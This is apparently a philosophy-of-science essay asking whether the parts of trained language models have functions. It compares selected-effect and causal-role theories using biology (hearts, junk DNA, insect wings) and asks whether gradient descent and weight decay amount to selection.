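Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that human feedback is too marginal a part of training to make the difference between states that have meaning and states that don't. Models such as GPT-3 already performed impressively before any such training. This worry is reasonable for meaning but has less force against the claim about function, because a short period of selection can change what a thing is for, even if most of its abilities are older.

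Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that a new use changes a thing's function only if it guides the thing's further development. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. After children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was made to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company seems to have left the basic product largely unchanged, so Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that it is still a water displacer. Language models resemble Play-Doh because developers train them further to answer questions or give advice. The argument concerns whole models, not their components.

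Claims about the function of a whole model usually require knowing only which training stages it went through and what each stage rewarded, and developers often publish at least an outline of this. But a model's function doesn't determine the functions of its components.

### From the model's task to its parts

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks when a pattern among a model's activations represents something in the world. For example, the activations that colour words produce are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, with similar colours close together. Because such resemblances are easy to find, Williams also requires that the model's processing be sensitive to the pattern and that the resemblance help explain the model's success at its task.

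This requires a standard of success, which Williams takes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. On Shea's account, an outcome is successful if outcomes of that kind helped to stabilise the behaviour that produces them. Natural selection and learning from feedback can both stabilise a behaviour, and a behaviour can also stabilise itself by helping an individual to survive. For a language model, the relevant process is learning from feedback during training.

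Williams illustrates the standard by supposing that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that few people have heard the news. A model continues "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The answer is false but still the most probable continuation. It is a success if the model has had only pretraining, because pretraining stabilised probable continuations, but a failure if post-training rewarded true answers.

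Williams then extends the standard from the whole model to its internal structures. Suppose the model uses an internal arrangement of countries and cities to find capitals. The arrangement might match real geography, or it might match how often the names occur together in text. These can differ, since "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Researchers could strengthen or weaken each match separately and see which change affects the model's success more. For a model with only pretraining, success would mean giving high probability to likely text.

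Williams applies this point to an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023), who found directions in two language models that tracked the latitude and longitude of places in the prompt. Moving the activations away from a city's true location made the models worse at naming its country. The experiment counted true answers, but Williams argues that it should have measured how probable the answers were as text, because both models had only been pretrained. Chen and colleagues also didn't compare geography with word statistics as explanations of the effect.

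On this approach, the researcher uses the training history to determine which capacity of the model to explain, then experiments on the finished network to find what each part contributes to that capacity. The researcher has to know what training rewarded, but not why training kept a particular structure. The approach therefore seems unable to distinguish a structure that training kept because of its contribution from one that contributes by luck.

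In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory starts with a component, using the case of Word2Vec, a 2013 method that trains a small network to predict missing words from the surrounding text. Researchers then extract some of the network's weights as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. Grindrod describes a well-known regularity among embeddings, in which the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen".

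Mallory applies Millikan's theory, in which a representation's content depends on the systems that use it and on how matching the world helped those systems perform their functions in the past. Mallory concludes that embeddings describe the contexts in which words appear. The embedding of "cat" would then be about how people use the word, not about cats. Mallory also classes embeddings as "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's term for representations that both describe a situation and direct a response. A bee's dance, for example, indicates where nectar is and sends other bees there.

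Word2Vec is a simple case, with no attention heads and no post-training. Even so, Mallory has to address which parts of a network carry content and whether the designers' intentions help determine a part's function. Mallory also distinguishes what an embedding represents from what its individual features represent. Anyone trying to assign selected-effect functions to the heads of a large language model would have to settle the same issues for a much more complicated system.

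### What makes a function claim true and what supports it

Researchers who say that training history matters to a component's function could mean two things. The constitutive claim is that history is part of what makes something the component's function. Millikan and Neander accept this about organs. The evidential claim is that history helps researchers find out what the component does. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other. A follower of Cummins, for example, can accept only the evidential claim.

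Even if past selection makes pumping the heart's function, other evidence can support the claim that pumping is its function. A standard objection to selected-effect theories, which García-Valdecasas and Deacon list among the known difficulties, overlooks this. William Harvey discovered that the heart's function is to pump blood about two centuries before Darwin published his theory. According to the objection, if functions depend on natural selection, Harvey had no grounds for his claim and was just lucky. But the heart's valves suit it so well for pumping that Harvey had good reason to think hearts exist because they pump, even without knowing how they came about. In the same way, a researcher might infer from the finished weights why training shaped a head as it did.

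If the constitutive claim is true, a missing training record might make it impossible to discover a component's function, even with the finished weights. If only the evidential claim is true, researchers have lost one source of evidence about that function.

### "Interpretability Creationism"

Naomi Saphra makes the evidential claim in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). Her title refers to methods that examine a model's final state but ignore how it developed. She compares the results to just-so stories such as "How the Leopard Got His Spots", which give appealing but unchecked explanations of a trait. For centuries, Europeans thought that a bird that fed a cuckoo chick was a generous host. Biologists saw that the cuckoo was exploiting the bird once they considered how the cuckoo's behaviour had evolved.

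Saphra argues that researchers too readily assume a model uses any pattern that makes sense to them. For example, they might find a neuron that responds to a single property of the text and conclude that the neuron is important. But the pattern could be vestigial, like the human tailbone, if it mattered earlier in training and no longer does. It could also be a side effect of training that never contributed anything. Saphra thinks researchers could easily mistake such leftovers for crucial parts because early training differs so much from late training.

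Researchers can intervene on the component and see what happens. Saphra says that causal claims require interventions, but that interventions can mislead. Researchers can often make only small changes to particular units, which may miss how features interact. Interventions such as zero ablation can also put the network in a state it never encountered in training.

Saphra's main example comes from her own research. She and her coauthors trained text classifiers repeatedly with different random seeds and found that the models fell into clusters that generalised differently to new data. They suspected that training had trapped the models in different basins, which are regions of possible weights where the loss is low. But one cluster might have contained slower runs that would have joined the better cluster after more training, so they examined several checkpoints. Models near the centre of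 either cluster became more strongly connected to the rest of their cluster as training continued, which supported the idea that they were trapped. Some other models, however, moved to the better cluster.

The example shows that checkpoints can distinguish between two explanations that fit the same finished models. But the group was asking how whole models came to differ, which is a question about training, so the example is only weak evidence that researchers need checkpoints to find out what a component does now.

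Another of Saphra's examples bears more directly on how a finished model works. Researchers have found that words close together in a sentence's grammatical structure tend to have similar representations. This could be because the model groups words by grammar, or because such words often occur together, as "football" and "match" do. Saphra thinks the training process favours the grammatical explanation for some models, because early in training they mostly encode relations between nearby words, and they learn longer-distance relations more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases. This is indirect evidence about how the finished models work, and an experiment that varied grammar and word frequency separately could test the same claim without any checkpoints.

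Saphra accepts that some claims need no training record, such as the claim that a neuron activates when a certain property is present. She proposes that researchers repeat their analysis on several checkpoints where these are available, as they are for the Pythia language models. None of this commits her to the constitutive claim. A vestigial structure misleads researchers because the finished model doesn't use it, which is a fact about the model's present state.

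### Does selection explain what a part does?

García-Valdecasas and Deacon reject the constitutive claim about organisms. Their main objection is that natural selection does no physical work. Organisms use energy to stay alive and reproduce, while selection passively filters traits, so citing past selection doesn't explain how a heart does anything. They argue that the claim also leads to an infinite regress. If a present heart has its function because earlier hearts worked well, and working well means performing a function, then those hearts needed even earlier ones to give them theirs, and so on.

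García-Valdecasas and Deacon would instead define function by the work a part does from moment to moment to keep the organism from breaking down. This definition seems hard to apply to a network's weights, which don't need such upkeep.

A defender of the selected-effects theory can answer the regress objection by distinguishing effects from functions. Neander's definition requires that earlier hearts pumped and that pumping helped, but not that pumping was already their function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, in discussing Dretske, that natural selection can't favour hearts for pumping unless some hearts already pump. The first hearts had a useful effect but no function, so the regress stops with them. Similarly, if an attention head's random initial weights happened to make it copy tokens slightly, copying would become its function only after training had strengthened the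 head because it copied.

A drawback of this answer is that a new trait has no function at first, however useful it is. Garson accepts this and says that a trait needs to go through a few rounds of selection before it has a function. The result is stranger for a model whose weights no longer change. If a user finds that a head helps with a task unlike anything in training, helping with that task is not the head's function and won't become its function unless someone trains the model further. García-Valdecasas and Deacon would say that the benefit comes first and that selection only preserves what is already functional.

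Their point about physical work is correct, but it doesn't refute the selected-effect account, which is meant to explain why a part is there and what counts as a failure of that part. Even if researchers knew that training had kept an attention head because it detected repeated tokens, they would still have to examine its weights to find out how it detects them.

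## The view that the two notions answer different questions

Pluralists about function keep both notions because they think neither can replace the other. On their view, causal-role functions help explain how a system works, while selected-effect functions help explain why a part is there. For example, a researcher who knows exactly how an attention head detects repeated tokens may still wonder why training produced such a head.

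### Tinbergen's four questions

Biologists separated these questions before philosophers began arguing about Wright and Cummins. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, listed four things to ask about a behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, what it contributes to survival and how it evolved. The answers can all be true together, as they are for sight. The lens focuses light on the retina. A young animal's eyes need light to form proper connections to the brain. Sight helps animals find food and avoid danger. Vertebrate eyes have a blind spot because of how the eye first evolved in that lineage.

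Two of the questions apply easily to an attention head. A researcher can ask how its weights produce its output and how much that output lowers the loss. Development and evolution are harder to separate. In animals, evolution shapes genes over many generations and development builds each body. In a network, training builds the individual and is also the only process that could have selected its parts. Developers reuse designs from one model in the next, but this explains why a network has attention heads, not why one of them detects repeated tokens.

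### Two kinds of explanation

Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, argues that Wright and Cummins each analysed a real and important notion of function. Suppose someone says that the function of myelin, the fatty sheath around some nerve fibres, is to let signals travel efficiently over long distances. This claim could help explain why the myelin is there, or how the brain performs complex tasks. It might be true on both readings, but the two explanations are different.

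Sometimes the readings conflict. A stretch of DNA that normally regulates cell division can mutate and help a tumour to develop. For a researcher explaining the tumour, this contribution is the DNA's causal-role function, but on the historical notion it is a malfunction. Godfrey-Smith accepts both descriptions. A pluralist can treat Garson's example of myasthenia gravis the same way. On this view, saying that muscle receptors have the function of causing paralysis sounds absurd mainly because people hear it as a claim about why the receptors exist.

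Philip Kitcher tried to unite the two notions through the idea of design, which he says can come from either people or natural selection. On his account, a part has a function if it helps a designed system meet some demand, even if nobody selected that part. If a screw falls into a machine and happens to connect two pieces that the designer forgot to connect, Kitcher says that connecting them is the screw's function.

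Godfrey-Smith replies with a case about fruit flies. Heat speeds up their development and makes the adults smaller, which seems to be an unavoidable result of their metabolism. Larger flies survive dry conditions better. In one Middle Eastern population the hot places are humid and the cool places dry, so the flies grow larger where it is dry. Around Puerto Rico the hot places are dry, so the same metabolism makes the flies smaller there. As Godfrey-Smith reads Kitcher, the metabolism has the function of adjusting size to dryness in the first population but not in the second. He thinks this mistakes luck for an evolved response. The metabolism has a causal role in both places, but selection did not favour it for this effect in either.

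Networks also have unavoidable features. For example, the architecture forces an attention head's weights over the available tokens to add up to 1. If this constraint helps a model with some texts and hinders it with others, it has a causal role in both cases, but training did not select it.

### Functional anatomy

Amundson and Lauder (1994), in *Function Without Purpose*, defend causal-role functions in evolutionary biology, where most philosophers thought only the historical notion belonged. Their main example is a fish's jaw. An anatomist who wants to explain how the jaw crushes things might find that one muscle moves a bone into position at a particular moment in the crushing cycle. That is the muscle's function in the jaw. The anatomist may have chosen this jaw because the fish eats snails, but the analysis doesn't mention snails. If the fish also made mating sounds with its jaw, the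 muscle would still have the same function in crushing.

A list of selected effects could not replace this analysis. If selection favoured the jaw for chewing, chewing may be the selected effect of every muscle and bone in it, although each makes a different contribution. A defender of the historical notion could answer that selection favoured each part for its own contribution. This claim would need separate evidence for each part, because selection for the whole doesn't show that selection shaped every property of its components.

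Millikan and Neander argued that biologists need selected effects even to classify organs, since a malformed heart that can't pump is still a heart. Amundson and Lauder answer that anatomists can identify a vertebrate heart by its tissue, its connections and its origin in the embryo, without knowing what selection favoured it for.

Amundson and Lauder also doubt that biologists can often discover selected effects. One of their examples is the origin of insect wings. Joel Kingsolver and Mimi Koehl tested physical models of insects and found that very short wings gave no aerodynamic advantage but helped the body warm up. Selection may therefore have favoured wings for temperature control first and for flight only after they had grown. Nobody can tell when selection for flight began.

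Another difficulty is that traits change together. Selection for endurance in lizards may also increase heart mass, body size and the number of eggs they lay. Biologists might establish that selection favours longer flights in a wild insect population and still not know whether it acts on wing area, muscle or enzymes. They would know the selected effect but not which trait has that effect as its function.

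Training causes a similar problem, because each update changes many components at once. But researchers with access to the training run are better placed than field biologists, because they can calculate how a small change to any weight would have affected the loss. In both fields, the problem makes evidence of selected-effect functions harder to get, but it doesn't show that parts lack them.

### Recent selection

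Godfrey-Smith's 1994 modern-history account counts only recent selection, so a function claim needs less history. It also makes sense of Tinbergen's distinction between his questions about survival value and evolution. Wright's formula leaves no room for that distinction, because on it a function already explains how a trait came to be there. Godfrey-Smith suggests that the evolutionary question is why the trait first became established, while the functional question is what has maintained it recently. Insect wings can then have the function of flight even if selection first favoured them for warmth, and biologists don't need to find when one effect took over from the other.

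It is unclear which part of a network's training would count as recent. If only post-training counts, an attention head could have one function at the end of pretraining and another a few thousand steps later, even though its weights had barely changed.

Critics also object that selection needs variation. If every member of a species has had the same useful trait for a long time, there may have been no worse variants for selection to remove. The modern-history account then implies that the trait has no function, however useful it is. A similar problem could arise late in training, when the updates to a head that already works well may be tiny, unless a setting such as weight decay keeps shrinking the weights and training has to keep restoring them.

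### Functions and the investigator's interests

Craver's perspectivalism, which makes functions relative to researchers' interests, can do without history altogether, because he thinks that nature contains causes but no purposes. In *Functions and Mechanisms*, he illustrates this with neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. Textbooks give six criteria for identifying one:

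1. The chemical is present in the sending cell's terminal.
2. The terminal releases enough of it, under the right electrical and chemical conditions, to affect the receiving cell.
3. Applying the chemical artificially has the same effect.
4. The sending cell makes the chemical.
5. Something removes it from the gap between the cells.
6. Drugs that imitate or block the transmitter have the expected effects.

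None of the criteria concerns how the chemical came to be there, so it would meet them even if it had arrived by chance. Similarly, the evidence for calling an attention head a Name Mover Head concerns where the head attends, what it copies and what happens when researchers intervene on it.

Craver accepts that a functional description can briefly indicate where a part came from, but says it can also pick out a behaviour to explain or place a part within a larger mechanism. He disagrees with defenders of selected effects about whether history gives some functions a special status. For Craver, the investigator's choice of what to explain comes first, even when the explanation turns out to be historical.

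Causal-role analysis is less informative where the mechanism is simple. Huneman (2013), in the essay collection *Functions*, gives the example of a tiger's fur. The fur makes the tiger harder for prey to see because it resembles its surroundings, and there is little more to the mechanism than that. Most of what is interesting about the colour is how selection favoured it. Vertebrate eyes, by contrast, have both a complicated mechanism and a long history of selection, so biologists can learn a great deal from either kind of explanation.

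### How much of the human genome is functional?

In biology, the choice between the two notions has changed estimates of how much of the human genome is functional. In 2012 the ENCODE consortium, a project to catalogue the functional elements in human DNA, reported that it had assigned biochemical functions to about 80% of the genome. Many biologists had thought that most human DNA was "junk" with no function. The journal *Science* announced the result under the headline "ENCODE Project Writes Eulogy for Junk DNA".

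ENCODE counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it encoded a product, such as a protein or an RNA molecule, or showed a reproducible biochemical signature, such as a protein binding to it. Activity in a single type of cell was enough.

Dan Graur and colleagues attacked this definition in *On the Immortality of Television Sets* (2013). They cited estimates that selection conserves less than 10% of the genome, and argued that if 80% were functional, at least 70% would have to perform functions that no mutation could harm. In 2014 Chris Rands and colleagues estimated that 8.2% of the human genome was currently under selection against harmful changes. That is about 250 million of the genome's roughly 3 billion letters, compared with 2.4 billion under ENCODE's definition.

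Biologists can make such estimates without a complete record of evolution. Copying errors constantly change DNA, and changes that make no difference to the organism build up at a roughly predictable rate. Suppose two species differ at 300 of every 1,000 positions in these neutral stretches, but at only 60 of every 1,000 in another stretch. If mutations arise equally often in both kinds of stretch, selection has probably removed about four fifths of the changes in the second. Rands and colleagues used the same reasoning but counted insertions and deletions of DNA instead of changed letters.

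The number also depends on how far back biologists look. Rands and colleagues found that only 2.2% of the human genome had remained under such selection in both the human and mouse lineages since they separated. Biologists can use the method to show that selection preserved a sequence without learning which of its effects was the reason, which limits what they can conclude about its function.

The critics treated ENCODE's figure as an example of causal-role function, but Cummins's definition is stricter than ENCODE's. A protein may bind to a stretch of DNA without helping the cell do anything. The biologist Sean Eddy proposed putting random DNA into cells as a comparison, because he expected some of it to show biochemical activity too. So even without considering selection, the proportion of the genome that helps explain how human cells work could be far below 80%. In 2014 members of the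 consortium published a review that treated biochemical, evolutionary and genetic evidence as complementary.

The comparison with networks holds for ENCODE's test. A neuron that activates when a model reads French resembles a stretch of DNA that binds a protein, because in neither case does the activity alone show that the part contributes to anything. The counterpart of Eddy's random DNA is a network with random weights, whose neurons will respond to some inputs more than others. The number of neurons counted as "functional" would depend on the definition, as the percentage of functional DNA does.

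The comparison fails for the critics' method. In biology, conservation is evidence of selection because mutation gradually changes whatever selection doesn't preserve. But under plain gradient descent, a weight that doesn't affect the loss has a gradient of zero and doesn't change, so a useless component can persist. Networks trained from different seeds also have no common trained ancestor, so they may be alike because they found similar solutions to the same task. Versions of one model that developers have trained further do share an ancestor, but a component may be the same in all of them because the extra training barely affected it.

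Interpretability researchers have other advantages over biologists. They can ablate all 144 heads of GPT-2 small one at a time, while nobody can delete each part of a person's genome. Developers can also save checkpoints during training, but there are no checkpoints of evolution.

### Which notion a claim uses

Pluralism is a weak guide to particular claims. Shaw (2016), in *Pluralism, Pragmatism and Functional Explanations*, complains that philosophers often speak of pluralism about biology without saying what they mean by it. If both notions are legitimate, the statement that a neuron "is for" producing French remains ambiguous. A researcher could support it with an ablation and then conclude from it that training favoured the neuron because it helped with French, which the ablation didn't test.

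Godfrey-Smith admits that there is no strong reason to use one word for both notions. He doubts that biologists will change their vocabulary, since both uses are well established, but asks philosophers at least to distinguish the two notions. A pluralist can do this by asking what a claim is supposed to explain. Saphra makes the same distinction in a Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, where she says that most interpretability researchers study how a model works while she studies why it works that way. She imagines a neuron that activates before the model outputs French and causes it to output more French when researchers raise the neuron's activation. This is evidence about how the model produces French, but it doesn't show why the model developed such a neuron.

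When a claim is unclear, it helps to ask what discovery would make the researcher withdraw it. The claim concerns a causal role if the researcher would withdraw it on learning that the neuron contributes nothing to French in the finished model, and it is historical if they would withdraw it on learning that the neuron's effect on French was a side effect of training for something else. Some claims combine the two notions, so either discovery would defeat them and they need both kinds of evidence. If the researcher can't say what would count against the claim, it isn't yet definite enough to test, and the pluralist can fairly attribute the problem to the claim.

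The ENCODE consortium defined "functional" in its paper, but many readers still took the 80% figure to mean that most human DNA was useful to the organism. This suggests that stating a definition once may not be enough. Researchers who want to avoid this misreading would have to repeat the definition wherever they repeat the number.

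## Whether gradient descent selects components

A component has a selected-effect function only if the process that shaped it can give things functions. Natural selection is the standard example of such a process. Gradient descent, by contrast, calculates its changes and can leave a useless component in place for as long as a useful one, although people often describe training as if useful components survived and useless ones died out. Whether gradient descent counts as selection depends on what selection requires.

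### What selection requires

In 2001 David Hull, Rodney Langman and Sigrid Glenn published a general account of selection to cover evolution, the immune system and learned behaviour. On their account, three things happen in repeated cycles:

1. Items vary.
2. Because of these differences, some items fare better than others in their environment.
3. The items that fare better leave more copies.

In the immune system, for example, different cells make different antibodies, and when a virus arrives, some of these cells multiply more than others.

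Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, adopts this account but allows the copying to be less exact. She illustrates the need for copying with rocks on a beach. Waves wear soft rocks into sand sooner than hard ones, so after a while mostly hard rocks remain. Kingsbury calls this process sorting. Nobody would say that a rock is hard in order to withstand the waves. But if rocks had offspring that inherited their hardness, today's rocks could be hard because of what hardness did for their ancestors, and their hardness could then have a function.

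### Checking the update rule

Ordinary training has no rival variants, because the training program holds one set of weights and changes all of them at once. The gradient does contain information about alternatives, since it shows how the loss would change if each weight were slightly different. A researcher could get nearly the same information by altering the roughly 124 million weights of GPT-2 small one at a time and rerunning the batch after each change. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, calculates it in a single backward pass without running any of the altered networks.

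Training does not eliminate any components either. New weights replace old ones even when they are worse, because the plain update rule does not check the result and undo bad updates.

The effects of weights on the loss determine the updates, which is the best reason to compare training with selection. But the gradient measures how a small change to a weight would affect the loss, not what the weight already contributes. A weight of zero may contribute nothing and still receive a large update, because the loss would fall if the weight were larger. Natural selection can't favour a trait before any organism has it. Conversely, a component that already works as well as it can has an average gradient of zero, however much the network depends on it. Gradient descent would repair such a component if something disturbed it, but otherwise leaves it alone.

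Copying is harder to assess. Kingsbury proposes that B can be a copy of A only if the two share some properties, A causes B to exist, and B would lack some of the shared properties if A had lacked them. An attention head at step 1,001 meets all three conditions relative to the same head at step 1,000. But Kingsbury doesn't think the conditions are enough. Last week's food may give someone the energy to find similar food this week, but the new food isn't a copy of the old. Even if successive versions of a head count as copies, each version has exactly one successor. No version leaves more copies than another, so gradient descent doesn't meet the third requirement on Hull and colleagues' list.

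### Learning that is not selection

Kingsbury writes about human and animal learning. Papineau had suggested that learning is a kind of selection, which would explain how a belief about something new, such as protons, could have a function although evolution never selected for it. Kingsbury replies that some learning may be selection but much is not.

Her most favourable case is a pigeon in a box with a button that releases food. The pigeon scratches the floor, pecks at various things and sometimes hits the button. Pecking the button brings food and the other behaviours don't, so the pigeon pecks it more and more often.

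It is less clear whether trial and error in people counts as selection. Kingsbury imagines a gardener who spends five years learning to grow good tomatoes. The gardener tries two varieties, keeps the better one, tries soils of different acidity, and finally adds nutrients as well. Each successful hypothesis gives rise to a modified one, much as a parent has offspring, until the final hypothesis passes every test and becomes a belief. That hypothesis survives without reproducing. Kingsbury allows that the example might still count as selection if the items that reproduce are the gardener's repeated actions or thoughts, but says that even this is plausible only in a carefully constructed case.

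In her view, learning from testimony is not selection. Someone who reads that Paris is the capital of France may come to believe it without having considered another city.

Pretraining resembles this reader more than the pigeon. The program shows the model a sentence that somebody has already written and adjusts the weights to make the next token in the sentence more probable. Other tokens lose probability when the right one gains it, so predictions compete, but it doesn't follow that components do.

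Some reinforcement learning is closer to the pigeon's case. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and the update makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. These variants actually occur, but they are variants of behaviour, all produced by the same heads and neurons. A researcher could accept that this training selected a way of answering and still doubt that it selected any particular head.

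### Retention without copying

Garson avoids the problem about copying because he thinks selection can work by retention alone. On his generalised selected effects theory (2017), a trait's function is an activity that caused its differential reproduction or differential retention in a population. Differential retention means that some items last longer than others. He argues that people accept the traditional theory because it explains why traits exist and how they can malfunction, and that a history of retention can explain both just as well. He therefore considers it arbitrary to restrict functions to things that reproduce.

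Garson and Papineau's *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* describes a rat in a new environment where red things are edible and blue things aren't. One neuron responds to red and another to blue, and each has a synapse, or connection, to a third neuron that triggers eating. If the rat's brain keeps the red neuron's synapse because eating red things gets it food, and eliminates the blue neuron's because trying blue things gets it nothing, the surviving synapse has the function of causing the rat to eat, even though it hasn't made copies of itself.

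A component might also gain a function merely by becoming stronger. Garson and Papineau allow that a group of synapses can gain a function when the brain strengthens it over another group. This makes their theory easier to apply to neural networks, because training changes components but seldom removes any.

The theory still has to exclude rocks on a beach, so Garson restricts selection to populations, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. How fast one rock wears away doesn't affect the others, so the rocks aren't a population. The components of a network do affect one another, because they are trained on the same loss. Once one attention head supplies a useful signal and the loss falls, other heads have a smaller gradient towards supplying the same signal.

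Other examples involving rocks are a problem for this solution. Neander pointed out that in a pile, hard rocks grind down the soft ones next to them. Garson replied that in a real population each member interacts with many others, not only with its neighbours. Critics then gave the examples of rocks that crash into each other as they roll down a mountain, and rocks in a tumbling machine, where every rock can hit every other. Garson accepts that his condition doesn't exclude these cases, and says the rockfall example calls for a substantial revision of the theory. If a network's components form a population only in the sense that tumbling rocks do, that isn't enough to give them functions.

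Garson and Papineau also exclude rocks by noting that selection often builds on its earlier results. Eyes became complex because later improvements added to earlier ones, whereas a hard rock that outlasts its neighbours doesn't develop anything further. Networks do well on this test because each update starts from the weights that the previous one left, and a later layer can come to depend on a signal that an earlier layer has learned to provide. But Garson and Papineau don't treat accumulation as necessary for every function, and accumulation alone doesn't supply any rivals.

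Another answer is to keep the copying requirement but let components inherit their functions. Millikan distinguishes direct functions, which come from selection, from derived functions, which a thing has because a mechanism with a direct function produced it to do a certain job. A chameleon's colour has the derived function of hiding the animal, even if it matches a shade of yellow that no earlier chameleon met, because evolution favoured the mechanism that changes its skin colour. Brandon Conley argues that synapses can get their functions in the same way, from the brain mechanisms that shape them.

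Developers designed the training program to lower the loss, so a component it produces could have a derived function without any selection among components. But it is hard to say which function. A chameleon's colour-changing mechanism has the specific job of matching the background, and this determines what each colour is for. Lowering the loss is a much broader job, which every trained component could inherit. To say that a head is for detecting repeated tokens, a researcher would still need to know that the head lowered the loss by detecting them when training shaped it.

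### Training as artificial selection

Simon Goldstein and B.A. Levinstein make the most direct case that training a network is a form of selection in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* They compare it to artificial selection, because weight configurations that reduce prediction error are more likely to be retained, much as traits that help an organism are more likely to persist. They concede what they call the crucial disanalogy, that mutations are random while training moves weights toward lower loss. They don't think this matters for theories that base meaning on function, because both processes optimise something and so create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

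Whether training calculates the direction of change or finds it by testing variants matters less than it seems. Suppose a training program made thousands of slightly altered copies of a network, scored them all on the same batch and moved the original weights towards the copies that did best. The copies would be real variants that were actually tested. With enough copies and small enough alterations, the average move would point in almost the same direction as the one that gradient descent calculates. It would be odd if an attention head trained by testing copies had a function and an identical head trained by gradient descent did not. Someone who holds strictly that functions depend on a history of selection could accept that result, but would have to explain why testing real copies makes such a difference.

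The appeal to optimisation is weaker. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl moves in the direction that lowers its potential energy, but this doesn't give the ball or its position a function. Moving towards a minimum is therefore not enough to give something a function. One difference is that developers choose the loss and build the program to lower it, but then the goal comes from design, and the argument no longer relies on selection.

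Goldstein and Levinstein's comparison also concerns whole configurations of weights. Selection in the ordinary sense does happen at that level when developers train several networks, compare their scores and keep the best. This may explain why one network was released and another was not, but it explains little about any one head, because the developers kept or discarded all of a network's heads together.

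A weaker historical claim survives these objections. Even if gradient descent isn't selection, training may have strengthened a head because stronger detection of repeated tokens would lower the loss. This claim about the causes of the head's weights also supports the explanation Wright wanted from functions, since it explains why the head is as it is by citing what the head does. People who reserve the word "function" for products of selection won't apply it here, but the explanation doesn't depend on the word.

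### Random starting weights as variants

A defender of selection might reply that variants exist within the network. Attention heads start with different random weights, so some are slightly better than others at detecting repetition at the start, and training amplifies those.

Suppose two components each add a number to the output, the correct total is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The components' contributions start at 0.02 and 0.01. If each contribution is a single weight, both weights have the same gradient at every step, so gradient descent increases them by the same amount. They end at 0.505 and 0.495, so the first contribution, which started twice as large as the second, ends only about 2% larger.

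Now suppose that each component's contribution is the product of two weights that start equal. The gradient for each weight is then proportional to the other weight in its pair, so both contributions grow by the same percentage at each step. The component that started twice as strong remains twice as strong, and the two contributions end at about 0.67 and 0.33. Either would have reached 1 alone, so each component limits the other's growth. An attention head is more like this example, because the matrix that determines what it copies is a product of two learned matrices.

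If one component also suits the task better, its advantage compounds. A component that grows by 1% per step is about 145 times as strong after 500 steps, while one that grows by 0.5% is only about 12 times as strong. This is close to selection under Garson's theory, since components differ, compete through the loss, and gain strength because of their effects.

The calculation assumes that each component's function stays fixed and only its strength changes, but training also changes what a component responds to. A head that detects repeated tokens after training may not have been the best at it before training, or may have had no detectable tendency to do it. Then training shaped the head more than it selected it. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin's "lottery ticket" experiments, published in 2019, are some evidence that the starting weights matter. They found small parts of networks that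 could match the whole network's accuracy when trained alone from their original random weights. But they identified these parts by first training the whole network and removing its smallest weights, so the experiments don't show that ordinary training works by selecting among such parts.

In *Pruning as Evolution*, Shah and Khan (2026) explicitly treat neurons and attention heads as competing populations. They multiply each unit's weights by a number, its "population mass", which rises or falls with a measure of the unit's fitness. A unit whose mass approaches zero is effectively extinct. They tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with 768 removable neurons. The full network was about 98% accurate. Removing 35% of the neurons after training reduced accuracy to about 95.5%, and removing half reduced it to about 88%.

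Shah and Khan present their model as an account of how networks come to have redundant parts, but they added the population masses and the rule that changes them to ordinary training. The experiment shows that developers can build selection among neurons into a network, not that selection happens without these additions. Accuracy also fell when they removed neurons, which shows that many of those neurons were still contributing something.

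### Weight decay

Many developers do add something to the plain update rule that works against useless weights. Weight decay shrinks each weight slightly at every step, in addition to the change from the gradient:

new weight = (1 − step size × decay) × old weight − step size × gradient

If a weight's gradient is zero, only weight decay changes it. With an illustrative step size of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, the weight keeps 0.99997 of its size at each step. It halves in about 23,100 steps, and after a million steps about a ten-trillionth of it is left. If a weight keeps its size despite this decay, something must be counteracting the decay.

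Weight decay keeps shrinking a component's weights, and usually the gradient of the loss counteracts it. A weight stops changing when its average gradient equals −decay × weight. With a decay coefficient of 0.1, a weight of 0.5 would settle where its average gradient is −0.05, so the loss would rise if the weight shrank slightly. Even when a component has stopped changing, then, the gradient is still maintaining it, and this can count as selection on the modern-history account, which considers only recent selection.

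Weight decay shrinks every weight by the same proportion regardless of the others, so it is not selection by itself. Combined with a shared loss, it comes closer to differential retention than plain gradient descent does, because components that lower the loss keep their strength while components that have no effect on it fade.

If a weight survives decay that had enough time to act, that is therefore some evidence that the weight was useful during training. Over 5,000 steps of post-training, the same settings would shrink an unused weight by only 14%. With a step size of 0.00001, which is more typical of that stage, it would shrink by 0.5%. A component that stopped being useful at the start of post-training could therefore look almost unchanged at the end. Developers also often exempt some weights from decay, so a researcher needs to know the settings as well as the final weights.

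A weight's survival under decay doesn't show how useful the weight was. Many optimizers divide each gradient by its recent typical size, so a tiny but consistent benefit can be enough to maintain a weight. Survival also doesn't show which of the weight's effects lowered the loss. If a head detects repeated tokens in names, lists and code, the same weights would survive decay whether one of these uses maintained the head or all of them did.

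In some parts of a network, the size of a component's weights is very weak evidence of its importance. A normalisation layer rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, so halving all the weights that feed directly into it makes practically no difference to its output. Weight decay can therefore shrink those weights without weakening the component.

Large weights are no more informative there. Because changing their overall size doesn't affect the loss, the gradient is at right angles to the list of weights, and by Pythagoras each plain gradient step makes the list slightly longer:

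new length² = old length² + step size² × gradient length²

The gradient also grows as the weights shrink, so this lengthening eventually balances the decay. The weights can settle at a steady size even if they provide no consistent benefit and their gradients are only random variation between batches.

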